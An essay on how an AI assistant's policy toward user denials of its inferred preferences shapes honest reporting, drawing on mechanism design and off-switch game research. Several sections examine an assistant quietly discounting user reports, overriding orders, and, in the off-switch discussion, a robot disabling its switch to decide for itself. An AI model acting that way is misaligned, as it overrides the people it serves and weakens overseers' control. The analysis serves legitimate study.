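# How an AI assistant's treatment of denials affects whether users report their preferences honestly

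## Denials, inferred preferences and the incentive to misreport

Some AI assistants choose things on a person's behalf, such as news stories, songs or replies to email. Besides following instructions, they usually estimate what the person wants from what they click, read, buy and skip. Sometimes the person sees the estimate, or notices its effects, and objects that it is wrong. The way the assistant resolves this conflicting evidence affects its next choice, and people who learn how it treats their objections can also change what they tell it. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules for people who have private information and their own aims. Philosophers and psychologists study the related question of how well people know what they want and how honestly they say it.

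For example, an assistant compiles a daily news digest and decides how many celebrity-gossip items to include, from 0 to 10. The user's true preference, θ, is the number that would suit them best, which is 6. The assistant estimates 8 from the user's reading habits; this is the inferred preference, s. The user replies that 8 is wrong and names a number, the report, r. The assistant then decides how many items to include, the outcome, a. The user's loss is (a − θ)², which is 0 for 6 items, 1 for 7 and 4 for 8. Squaring the gap makes a big miss much worse than a small one and treats too much gossip and too little as equally bad.

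### Four reasons for a denial

A denial is a report that rejects the inferred preference. The simplest reason for a denial is that the inference is wrong. For example, a user taps on gossip headlines while waiting for a train, and the assistant infers from the taps that their interest in gossip is 8. Their actual interest is 6, and they say so.

Sometimes users are mistaken about their own preferences. A user who remembers scrolling past the gossip but forgets the evenings spent reading it may sincerely ask for 4 items when 6 would suit them better. Formal models exclude this case by assuming that a true preference θ exists and that the user knows it.

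Other users know that 6 is right but say 4 because they expect the assistant to settle halfway between 8 and 4. They are right that 8 is too many, but the number they give is false. Kido (2023), in *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, gives a starker case. A policymaker assigning two treatments knows that people do worse, on average, under the one they prefer, so the rule gives everyone the treatment they did not ask for. Anyone who knows the rule and wants treatment 1 asks for treatment 0, which carries no penalty and defeats the purpose of the rule.

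People can also misreport their preferences to influence later questions. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe an experimenter who wants to measure a subject's taste for risk. She offers a choice between a lottery and a sure payment, raises the payment step by step, and stops once the subject takes it. She then pays out one of the choices at random. A subject who knows this keeps choosing the lottery even after he prefers the payment, because each refusal brings a higher offer. An assistant that uses today's answers to adjust tomorrow's digest gives its user a similar reason to misreport.

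Finally, a user may say 4, or 0, because a taste for gossip looks bad, whether to other people or to himself or herself.

Steering and image concerns lead users to misreport, which means stating a preference that differs from the one they know they have. The user who forgets the evenings of gossip says something false, but this isn't a misreport because the user believes it.

### Why the assistant often cannot tell

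Suppose the assistant receives a report of 4. A user whose true preference is 4 would send it, but so would a user whose true preference is 6 and who misjudges it, expects to bargain, or feels embarrassed. The assistant can't use their reading history to tell these users apart, because the user is disputing what that history means. Someone who loves gossip and won't admit it could tap on the same things as someone who is merely bored.

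Looking for signs of lying in the wording of a denial would, at best, help the assistant separate sincere denials from insincere ones. It would not show whether a sincere denial meant that the assistant's inference was wrong or that the user was honestly mistaken. The signs are also weak. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on software that classifies statements as truthful or deceptive, and pooled the results of 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods. Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points when researchers tested models on a different dataset from the one used in training, which is roughly the position of an assistant with a new user.

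Three-quarters accuracy is less useful if most denials are honest. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 denials are misreports, and a detector is right 74% of the time about both honest and dishonest denials. It flags 74 misreports and 234 honest denials, so about three in four of the denials it flags are honest.

Lies about one's own mind are probably harder to detect than the average lie. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, defined deception as a mismatch between what people claim and what they believe, regardless of the facts. They had German- and English-speaking participants argue for a given statement and also say whether they believed it. Detectors that did well on older collections of lies performed near chance on these arguments. Large language models, including larger ones, mostly answered "truthful", while prompting them to reason step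 by step made them err towards "deceptive" instead. In their explanations, the models treated factual accuracy and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty, and a report of one's own taste is almost entirely personal opinion. Newer models may do better, but the usual linguistic cues of lying had almost no correlation with which arguments were insincere, so they would have little evidence to use.

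### Three policies

An assistant that does not know why a user denies an inference still needs a rule for choosing a from r and s. Deference means acting on the report alone, overriding means acting on the inference whatever the user reports, and discounting means mixing the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the report. Discounting is quiet if the assistant does not tell the user about it. The rules give the following results for the user who wants 6 items when the assistant has inferred 8.

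| Policy | Rule | User says 6 | User says 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | a = r | 6 items, loss 0 | 4 items, loss 4 |
| Overriding | a = s | 8 items, loss 4 | 8 items, loss 4 |
| Discounting, w = ½ | a = wr + (1 − w)s | 7 items, loss 1 | 6 items, loss 0 |

The same person with the same taste should therefore say 6 to a deferring assistant and 4 to a discounting one. With an overriding assistant, their answer makes no difference.

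### Mechanisms and incentive compatibility

Economists would call each of these policies a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz used the word in 1960 for a system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The digest is among the simplest mechanisms, with one participant whose message is a number.

Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. A mechanism that asks people for their private information is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for each of them, that is, a best choice whatever the others do. Both definitions appear in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that the prize committee compiled when Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the Nobel prize in economics. Deference meets this condition because any report other than 6 leaves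 the user worse off, but discounting at half weight does not meet it.

Overriding also meets the condition, but only trivially, because nobody gains or loses by lying. Kido points to a clinical trial whose organisers told participants that chance alone would decide their treatment, and then asked which treatment they preferred. Their answers could not affect which treatment they received, so they had no material reason to answer truthfully.

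The survey also reports Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that, in quite general settings, the only mechanism that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy is dictatorship, where one person chosen beforehand always gets his or her favourite outcome. That is bad news for a society, but a digest has only one reader, and deferring to that reader about the gossip column makes him or her the dictator in this sense.

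When several people send messages, economists often settle for a weaker standard, which requires only that telling the truth be each person's best choice in expectation, given that the others are truthful too. The Academy's summary for general readers, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), helps to illustrate the difference with an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter may want to buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, he buys the piano at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more than Erika did. But Erika gains by naming slightly more than her true value, because she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter names less than his true value for the same reason. If their values are equally likely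 to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium of this kind they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25.

A broker could ask Erika and Peter for their true values and shade each one by the amount that person would have chosen. Lying to the broker would amount to naming a different price, and each has already found that no other price does better, so both tell the truth. But if Erika learned that Peter was about to overstate his value, she would do well to overstate hers, so the broker's scheme is incentive-compatible only in the weaker sense.

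The broker illustrates a general result, the revelation principle. For any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that asks people for their private information and produces the same outcome. The proof is the same as for the piano. Suppose a person of type t does best to send the message m(t). The new mechanism asks for the person's type and sends the corresponding message on their behalf. Claiming to be type t′ then has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the original mechanism, where the person did at least as well by sending m(t). Because the new mechanism produces the same outcomes, Erika and Peter still miss every sale in which their values are less than a quarter apart.

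To apply the principle to the digest, suppose the assistant announces that it will discount reports at half weight, and keeps to that. With s = 8 the outcome is (r + 8)/2, and a user who wants θ items does best to report 2θ − 8. Reports cannot go below 0 or above 10, so the outcome always lies between 4 and 9, and a user who wants 2 items reports 0 and gets 4. The assistant could give every user the same digest, and get honest reports, by providing the number the user asks for if it is between 4 and 9 and the nearer end of that range otherwise. So if the user understands the policy, discounting gives the inference no more influence than a fixed range would, and the assistant no longer gets an honest report.

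One could also leave the misreport in place and correct for it afterwards. In Echenique and Prasad's experiment, the point at which a subject takes the sure payment rises steadily with tolerance for risk, so the experimenter can work back from the inflated answer to the true one. She can do this safely because the subject's payment does not depend on what she concludes. An assistant's conclusions, however, affect the outcome. If it corrected a report of 4 back to 6 and then applied its half weight to the 6, it would include 7 items, and a user who saw this coming would say 0 instead of 4. When an assistant is free to reinterpret reports, the user's best report depends on how they expect it to do so.

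### Whether a person can lie about a preference

All of this assumes that people can misreport their preferences. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong found this possibility puzzling in *Using lying to detect human values* (2018). He starts from the result that behavior alone does not determine what an imperfectly rational agent wants. If nobody could check a person's values even in principle, it is hard to see how that person could lie about them, or why people who claim values they plainly lack should grimace and hesitate as other liars do.

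Under the definition that Velutharambath and colleagues use, a statement is a lie if it differs from what the speaker believes. A user who believes that 6 items would be right but says 4 has therefore lied, whether or not anyone else could ever establish that the honest answer was 6.

Armstrong's answer is that people carry a model of their own values, which we use to define what those values are. They use the same model to interpret other people, and because these models are broadly alike, people tend to agree about who wants what. People's own values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about those values sets off the same reactions as lying about a fact. Armstrong therefore proposed training an AI system to detect lies about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of statements about values, as one more way for it to learn what people value.

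Armstrong openly states that the proposal depends on lies about values resembling lies about facts. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this assumption in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They trained two small versions of the language model FLAN-T5 on true and invented accounts of past experiences and future plans, then tried them on true and false statements of opinion about topics such as abortion. The models scored 53% and 49%, no better than guessing. When trained on opinions instead, they scored 81% and 83%. One cue also reversed between the two kinds of statement, with concrete words more common in truthful statements about plans but in false statements of opinion.

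That counts against the proposal, though less than it first appears. The models did nearly as badly when the unfamiliar material was experiences or plans, at 54% to 56%, so the difficulty may be in transferring lie detection from any subject to another. Armstrong also had faces and hesitations in mind, which written text leaves out.

A commenter under the post disputed the premise, arguing that people who claim values they obviously lack are often not lying. In most cases the commenter had seen, these people believed they were kind or fond of animals and unconsciously ignored everything they did that showed otherwise.

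Philosophers call this self-deception. On the minimal account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief against the evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The motive distinguishes self-deception from an innocent slip of memory. Self-deception also differs from lying because, as Wehofsits (2023) explains in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, people who deceive others must be aware that they do not believe what they are saying. A person whose self-deception has succeeded merely passes on a false belief. A self-deceived reader of gossip therefore belongs with the users who are mistaken, even if the mistake is convenient. No policy that rewards honesty will directly change what such a user says, because the user is already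 being honest.

Self-deception is a problem for Armstrong's proposal too. Wehofsits reports a controversial thesis of the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers, that self-deception evolved because it spares people the telltale signs of conscious lying. If the thesis is right, even a very good lie detector would pass many of the professed values that most need checking. Letting the self-model define the values is also a problem. Someone who sincerely thinks of himself as an animal lover would then value animals by definition, however he treated them, and nobody could ever be wrong about their own tastes. Defining θ as the outcome that would suit the user best, rather than as the user's picture of it, allows for such mistakes.

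Some people only half know their own preferences. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020), the philosophers Timothy Chan and Guy Kahane discuss what makes an assertion insincere. They find persuasive counterexamples to the obvious test, which is whether the speaker believes what he or she says. One rival test is whether the speaker believes that he or she believes it. A user who asks for 4 items, and means it, but opens the gossip first every morning might pass the second test and fail the first.

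Vague wording leaves the most room for this. Another commenter on Armstrong's post called "I value animals" a pretty worthless statement, and thought it more informative to say that one values animals more than economic growth. Similarly, a user who says "I'm not much of a gossip reader" could want 2 items or 8, while a user who asks for 6 can at least compare that number with what they read in a morning.

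## Deferring to what the user says

With a deferring assistant, a user who wants 6 gossip items does best to say 6, even if the assistant's estimate is 8. The same holds for any other preferred number, because the loss is (r − θ)², which is smallest when r = θ. The argument doesn't depend on the squaring, since a user who minds an extra item much more than a missing one still gets the number they want only by saying it.

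The argument's premises are that the user cares only about the outcome, knows which outcome is best, and gets exactly what they report. Each of these premises can be false.

### Testing the premises

A user may care about more than today's outcome. Asking for gossip may be embarrassing, for example, or the assistant may use the report again later. Suppose a user wants 6 items, and the assistant defers today but for the following week sets the number halfway between today's report and its old estimate of 8. If the user says 6, they get 6 items today and 7 on each of the next seven days, for a total loss of 7. If they say 4, they lose 4 today and nothing after that, because halfway between 4 and 8 is 6. So the assistant has to defer every time it uses the report.

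Users may also be wrong about what they want. The user who has forgotten the evenings of gossip asks for 4 items, gets them, and loses 4, the same as if the assistant had ignored the request and sent 8. Deference keeps the user's report honest but doesn't correct the mistake in it. An assistant that cares only about the user's loss, and must either defer or override, should compare its own errors with the user's. A user who is always off by 1 item, in either direction, loses 1 under deference, but would lose 4 if overridden by an assistant that is always off by 2.

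How well users know their own preferences may depend on the assistant's policy. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) models a decision-maker who leaves a choice to someone who must first work out which option is best. That person sees which options are available, then decides how much effort to spend finding out. More effort makes success more likely, but someone with little control over the decision gains little from finding out. A user therefore has some reason to notice what they enjoy if the assistant acts on their requests, but none if it always overrides them.

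Finally, users may not get what they report, or may not expect to. If the assistant always adds one item to the request, a user who wants 6 and notices this will ask for 5. Users' expectations matter as much as the assistant's actual rule, so deference only produces honest reports from users who know about it and believe it. A user who wants 6 but wrongly thinks the assistant will split the difference says 4, and a deferring assistant sends 4, for a loss of 4.

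A subtler failure occurs when the assistant defers on one number but the user cares about several. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, give the example of a firm's owner who must set budgets for two products. The manager knows the ideal budget for each, but the owner has time to take in only one figure. The two agree on the ideal budgets and differ only in which errors they mind most. If the manager cares about the total, and the owner uses the figure to set the first product's budget, the manager will inflate it whenever the second product needs more money. If the owner asks for the total instead, the manager has no reason to misreport it. Similarly, a user who wants ten light items, and knows that the assistant will include only two sports stories, may ask for eight gossip items when their favourite mix has six. The assistant would do better to ask about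 the total, or about both numbers.

### Why an assistant would choose to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot whose only goal is to serve a human would let her overrule it. The robot has a possible action worth U to her, where U is negative if the action would harm her. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for the values U might take.

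Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 3 and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human stops the action exactly when it would harm her, and the average rises to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does better by waiting, although it gains very little.

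The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that the human is rational. If she makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 2.1 − 2.7q, so the robot should wait only if she errs less than about 22% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure the action was good, instead of 70%, it should wait only if she errs less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

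They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises with U on average, and Pr(C) is the chance that she reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The term with σ² is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. The subtracted term is what waiting would cost if she reversed the robot's decisions at random.

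Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any belief distribution and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They also pointed out that the game applies to any machine that can leave a decision to a person, not only one with an off switch. This includes an assistant deciding how much gossip to send.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making a robot less sure of itself in simulations where it first gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

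This kind of deference is a problem for the honesty argument because it's conditional. The robot defers because it is unsure, and an assistant that reasoned the same way would stop deferring once it had seen enough of a user's reading or enough of the user's mistakes. Users who expect this can't count on getting what they say they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's decision is the only evidence about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, as an assistant can from a user's reading history, it might disable the switch, gather evidence that way and then decide for itself.

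The assistant may also know things that the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for permission, she does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human can do better with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

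They also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. This favours deferring to the user on questions of pure taste, where the user has the relevant knowledge. The case for deference is weaker when the user asks for six gossip items and the assistant can see that only three are worth reading.

The human cannot lie in any of these models, because she can only allow or stop the action. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human first tell the robot how she ranks pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then makes a new risotto, leaves things as they are, or lets her decide. They conclude that ranking the options honestly is always best for her, because the robot uses what it learns only to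 get her what she wants.

They allow one exception, for a person with noisy judgment. She may momentarily rank her usual risotto above a new one that would suit her better, and the message that best serves that ranking then leads the robot to the wrong estimate. This is closer to a mistake than a lie. They expect the advantage of misleading the robot to vanish if the two interact repeatedly, but they leave the proof for later.

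Benavoli and colleagues also studied when the robot defers to the human. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never let her decide. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and fairly crude ways of tracking it worked nearly as well as the best one. If each message carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

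The honesty result requires the robot and the human to share a goal and to agree about how noisy her judgments are. Benavoli and colleagues assume this agreement but concede that it is unlikely in practice. Suppose the news assistant wants only what is best for the user, but considers the user's memory only as reliable as its own estimate of 8. It will then settle halfway between 8 and the user's report. A user who agrees about their memory will say 6 and be content with 7. A user who is sure of 6 will say 4 to bring the result to 6. This second user shares the assistant's goal but misreports because they disagree about how reliable the user's memory is. If the assistant defers to the report, the user no longer has this reason to lie, even if they still disagree.

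### When the assistant wants something else

An assistant's aims may differ from the user's wishes. It might think that less gossip would be good for the user in the long run, or it might consider the people being gossiped about. It still needs to know how much gossip the user wants, because the amount it thinks is right depends on that. It could listen to the user and then decide for itself, or it could let the user decide.

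Economists call the first arrangement cheap talk, because sending a message carries no penalty and binds nobody, and they call the second delegation. The standard comparison uses a simple case, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) analyses in full. Let z be the outcome that the assistant thinks best, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The user's true preference, θ, is always higher by a fixed bias b, so θ = z + b. Only the user knows θ, and therefore z. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its own ideal. If 1 represents ten gossip items and b = 0.1, the user always wants one more item than the assistant thinks is good for them.

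Without communication, the assistant's best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of z, 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose the assistant asks the user for a number, and its own ideal is 0.1 below the user's. If it believed the answer and subtracted 0.1, a user who wanted 0.6 would ask for 0.7. If it expected this and subtracted 0.2, the user would ask for 0.8. The user therefore can't credibly report an exact number, but can credibly report a range. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the informed side in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

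At b = 0.1, the user can say "a little" or "a lot". Suppose users say "a little" when z is below 0.3 and "a lot" when it is above. The assistant responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A user on the boundary has z = 0.3 and wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so they don't mind which they get. Users who want less than 0.4 prefer 0.15 and those who want more prefer 0.65, so nobody gains by using the wrong word. The assistant's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A third word wouldn't work because each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4, and three such intervals would take up at least 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

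A longer conversation barely reduces the assistant's loss. Goltsman and colleagues show that for a bias b of up to 1/8, the smallest loss achievable in a conversation of any finite length is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here. They also show that a neutral mediator who only makes recommendations could not reduce it further.

If the assistant defers instead, the outcome is always 0.1 above its ideal, so its loss is 0.1² = 0.010. This is about a third of its loss when it listens to the user and then decides. Deferring only up to a cap of 1 − b, or 0.9, reduces the loss slightly further.

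| What the assistant does | Assistant's expected loss | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without asking | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Listens to one message, then decides | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Defers fully | 0.010 | 0 |
| Defers up to a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |

Listening does badly because users who know that the assistant will use their answers against them give vague answers, and at this level of disagreement the lost detail is worse for the assistant than the extra gossip. Cheap talk can also go worse than the table suggests. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that alongside any informative pattern of communication there are less informative ones, down to complete babbling. In that case the assistant ignores what users say, so they have no reason to say anything meaningful, which makes the assistant right to ignore them. Delegation avoids this risk because the user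 chooses.

The advantage of deference shrinks as the disagreement grows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker should delegate rather than communicate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to their uncertainty. In the standard case, where b is the size of the disagreement, full deference produces an expected loss of b². This exceeds the loss from deciding without asking, 0.083, once b is above about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the other side's choice typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

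A neutral mediator can do better than full deference: at b = 0.3, Goltsman and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 0.07 with the mediator, compared with 0.09 for full deference. The mediator adds random noise to what it passes on, which weakens the link between a user's words and the outcome and so gives users less reason to exaggerate. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that an intermediary biased in the opposite direction can also make communication better than delegation for some levels of disagreement. But a cap of 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.054 at b = 0.3, so the assistant has a better option than either full deference or neutral mediation.

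The difference between listening to the user and deferring to them also depends on having many possible outcomes. *Accept or Reject* examines decisions with only two outcomes and finds that informative cheap talk leads to the same result as delegation when the decision-maker has no information of their own. If the only question is whether to include a gossip column, an assistant that gives any weight to the user's yes or no is in effect letting the user decide.

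A cap of 0.9 affects users who want more than 0.9. The assistant's own ideal for these users lies between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9, so the cap is what the assistant would choose for them if it knew nothing else about them. As the bias grows, the best cap falls, and at b = 0.5 it reaches the midpoint and leaves the user no choice.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no rule does better than the cap, even one that uses chance. The assistant therefore would do no better by also trimming requests below the cap, even though each of them is 0.1 too high by its standards. If it trimmed all requests in some lower part of the range by a small amount, users would ask for more unless higher requests brought a riskier outcome. The assistant would have to add randomness to those outcomes and to all the ones above them. At b = 0.1, its loss from this randomness would be more than five times its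 gain from the trimming.

All of this assumes the assistant keeps to the arrangement after hearing the request. A user who asks for 0.5 has revealed that the assistant's own ideal is 0.4, so the assistant would then rather provide 0.4. *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that, in this kind of model, any difference in preferences or beliefs is enough to create this temptation. If the assistant gives in, the arrangement reverts to cheap talk.

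### The fixed range

The cap works like the fixed range of 4 to 9 that could replace discounting and lead users to report honestly, except that it has only one limit. In both cases, the assistant sets the limits before the user says anything, and gives anyone who asks for something outside them the nearest limit. The assistant can use the inferred preference to help set the limits, but never combines it with the user's report.

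Suppose the assistant infers that a user wants 8 items and sets limits of 5 and 10. If the user actually wants 6, they say 6 and get 6. If the limits are 7 and 9 instead, they say 6 and get 7. No other report would get them fewer, because reporting 7 or less always gets 7 and reporting more gets more than 7.

In that case the user gains nothing by lying, but saying 4 wouldn't hurt them either. They would have a reason to be honest if they didn't know the limits. If they think the limits might be 5 and 10, saying 4 risks getting them 5 items when they could have had 6. As long as the assistant fixed the limits beforehand, an honest report is best whatever the limits turn out to be.

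The rule selects the median, or middle value, of the report and the two limits. If the report is 6, limits of 5 and 10 give 6, and limits of 7 and 9 give 7. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, derives this one-person rule as the simplest case of a theorem about voting.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved the theorem for people with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it on either side. He considered rules that ask people only for their favourites. He showed that if a rule treats everyone alike, never lets anyone gain by lying, and never chooses an outcome when everybody would prefer another, it must take the median of the reported favourites and some fixed ballots. The fixed ballots are numbers that the designer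 chooses in advance, and there must be fewer of them than people.

With one user, there are no fixed ballots, so the median is simply the user's vote. Full deference is therefore the only rule that meets all of Moulin's conditions. If the rule may sometimes choose an outcome that the user likes less than another, it can have one more fixed ballot than there are people. For one user, that allows two fixed ballots, which set the limits of the range.

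The theorem also shows that even a group can make honesty a dominant strategy without a dictator if preferences are single-peaked, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed is impossible in general. Suppose three people want 2, 6 and 9 gossip items in a shared digest, and the digest includes the median of the numbers they report. If everyone is honest, it includes 6. The person who wants 2 can't lower that by saying 0, and could only raise it by naming a number above 6.

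With a single user, no other kind of rule works, because the user can choose among all the outcomes that some report would produce. If an honest report didn't produce the best of these for the user, they would send a different one. A rule that gets honest reports must therefore give every user their favourite from a fixed set of outcomes. Averaging the report with the inference doesn't do this, since a user who wants 6 does better by saying 4.

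The menu could have a gap. An assistant might offer 0 to 3 items or 7 to 10, and choose the permitted number nearest to the user's report. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, showed that if people dislike errors in both directions equally, as with squared losses, some rules with such jumps also give users no reason to misreport. But a user who wants 6 items and hates having too much gossip might prefer 3 to 7, and would then do better to say 4. Without gaps, users have no reason to misreport whichever direction they mind more, so the assistant doesn't need to know which one it is.

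Leaving a hole in the menu can still make sense. Ball and Gao find that when the person choosing has to work out what is best, and the two sides' aims are fairly close, the best menu has a cap and also leaves out the options around the one that the person would pick without thinking. Without those options, the person loses more by not working out what is best. For example, users who would say 5 out of habit might pay more attention to their reading if 5 weren't available. The hole doesn't encourage lying if users pick from the menu themselves, since the assistant then doesn't have to guess which side of the hole they would prefer. But it does hurt users who think about it and find that they want 5.

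Limits can also protect users from their own mistakes. With limits of 5 and 10, anyone who asks for 4 gets 5. This reduces the loss from 4 to 1 for a user who wants 6 but asks for 4 by mistake, and raises it from 0 to 1 for a user who really wants 4. If these are the only two kinds of people who ask for 4, the lower limit reduces the average loss when more than a quarter of them are mistaken. The assistant can judge this from what it knows about users in general, without deciding whether to believe a particular user.

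If the limits depend on the inference, though, users may have a reason to change their behavior. Suppose the assistant always sets the limits one item below and one item above its estimate. If the estimate is 8, a user who wants 6 faces limits of 7 and 9. They can't gain by misreporting, but they could skip the gossip for a while until the estimate fell to 7. Their report would still be honest, but their reading history would reflect their preferences less accurately. An assistant could avoid this by using evidence that the user can't easily influence, such as the habits of other readers, but the limits would then suit the individual less well.

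When the user has several things to choose, the assistant can usually do better than setting a separate limit on each. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) analyzes a case where the person choosing wants more of two quantities than the decision-maker would like. If the disagreement is large, separate caps would leave the person no choice, but a single cap on the total still leaves some, because the person can trade one quantity for the other. If the disagreement is small, the best boundary is a curve. For the digest, this might mean limiting gossip and sport together and letting the user divide the space between them.

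## Overriding what the user says

If an assistant narrows its fixed range until both limits equal its own estimate, the user has nothing left to choose. Exaggerating no longer helps, and a user who has forgotten the evenings of gossip can't do harm by asking for too little. The case for overriding therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for sometimes disregarding an order. In the paper's model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, some of which are mistakes. The robot aims to satisfy her preferences but has to infer them from her orders. Each time, it can either obey the order or act on its estimate of what she prefers.

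For example, suppose a user who wants 6 gossip items asks for a number each morning and is always off by 2, too high as often as too low. An assistant that sends the number requested has a loss of 4 every day. If it instead sends the average of all n requests so far, its expected loss is 4/n, which is 1 after four requests and about 0.13 after thirty.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of this kind never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the end, it follows the human's orders only when they are right. The more mistakes she makes, the longer the robot takes to learn her preferences, but the more it eventually gains by using its own estimate of them.

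This robot still depends on what the human says, because it overrules today's order based on earlier ones. The human's orders in the model are also always sincere. But a user who wanted 6, asked for 8 by mistake on the first day, and knew that the robot averaged orders would say 4 on the second day to bring the average to 6. To remove this incentive to misreport, the assistant has to ignore what users say and estimate their preferences from their behavior.

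### An experiment with choices and prompts

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better through choices or through words. The 267 subjects, all US adults, first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt describing how an agent should choose for them, and finally made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted these final choices from the subject's first 13 choices, and another predicted them from the prompt alone. Subjects had good reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus came from a randomly selected lottery that an agent might have chosen.

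The agent with the choices matched 74% of later decisions, the agent with the prompt matched 71%, and an agent that had no information about the subject matched 65%. Two choices worked as well as the prompt if they came from difficult pairs, or from pairs designed to expose departures from the standard theory of rational choice. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, raised the match rate only to 68%.

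The subjects' own prompts did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a prompt from a subject's first 13 choices, an agent using it matched 73%, statistically no different from an agent given the choices directly. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as the subjects'.

Choices had the largest advantage for subjects who often departed from the standard theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The theory implies that dividing both chances by four should not change which option a person prefers. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch like this have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show up in their choices.

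Individual results varied a lot. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with either. Before making the later choices, subjects picked which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they often misjudged which agent would do better, or by how much. So an assistant couldn't have reliably determined which worked better for each person by asking whether to trust their words or their choices.

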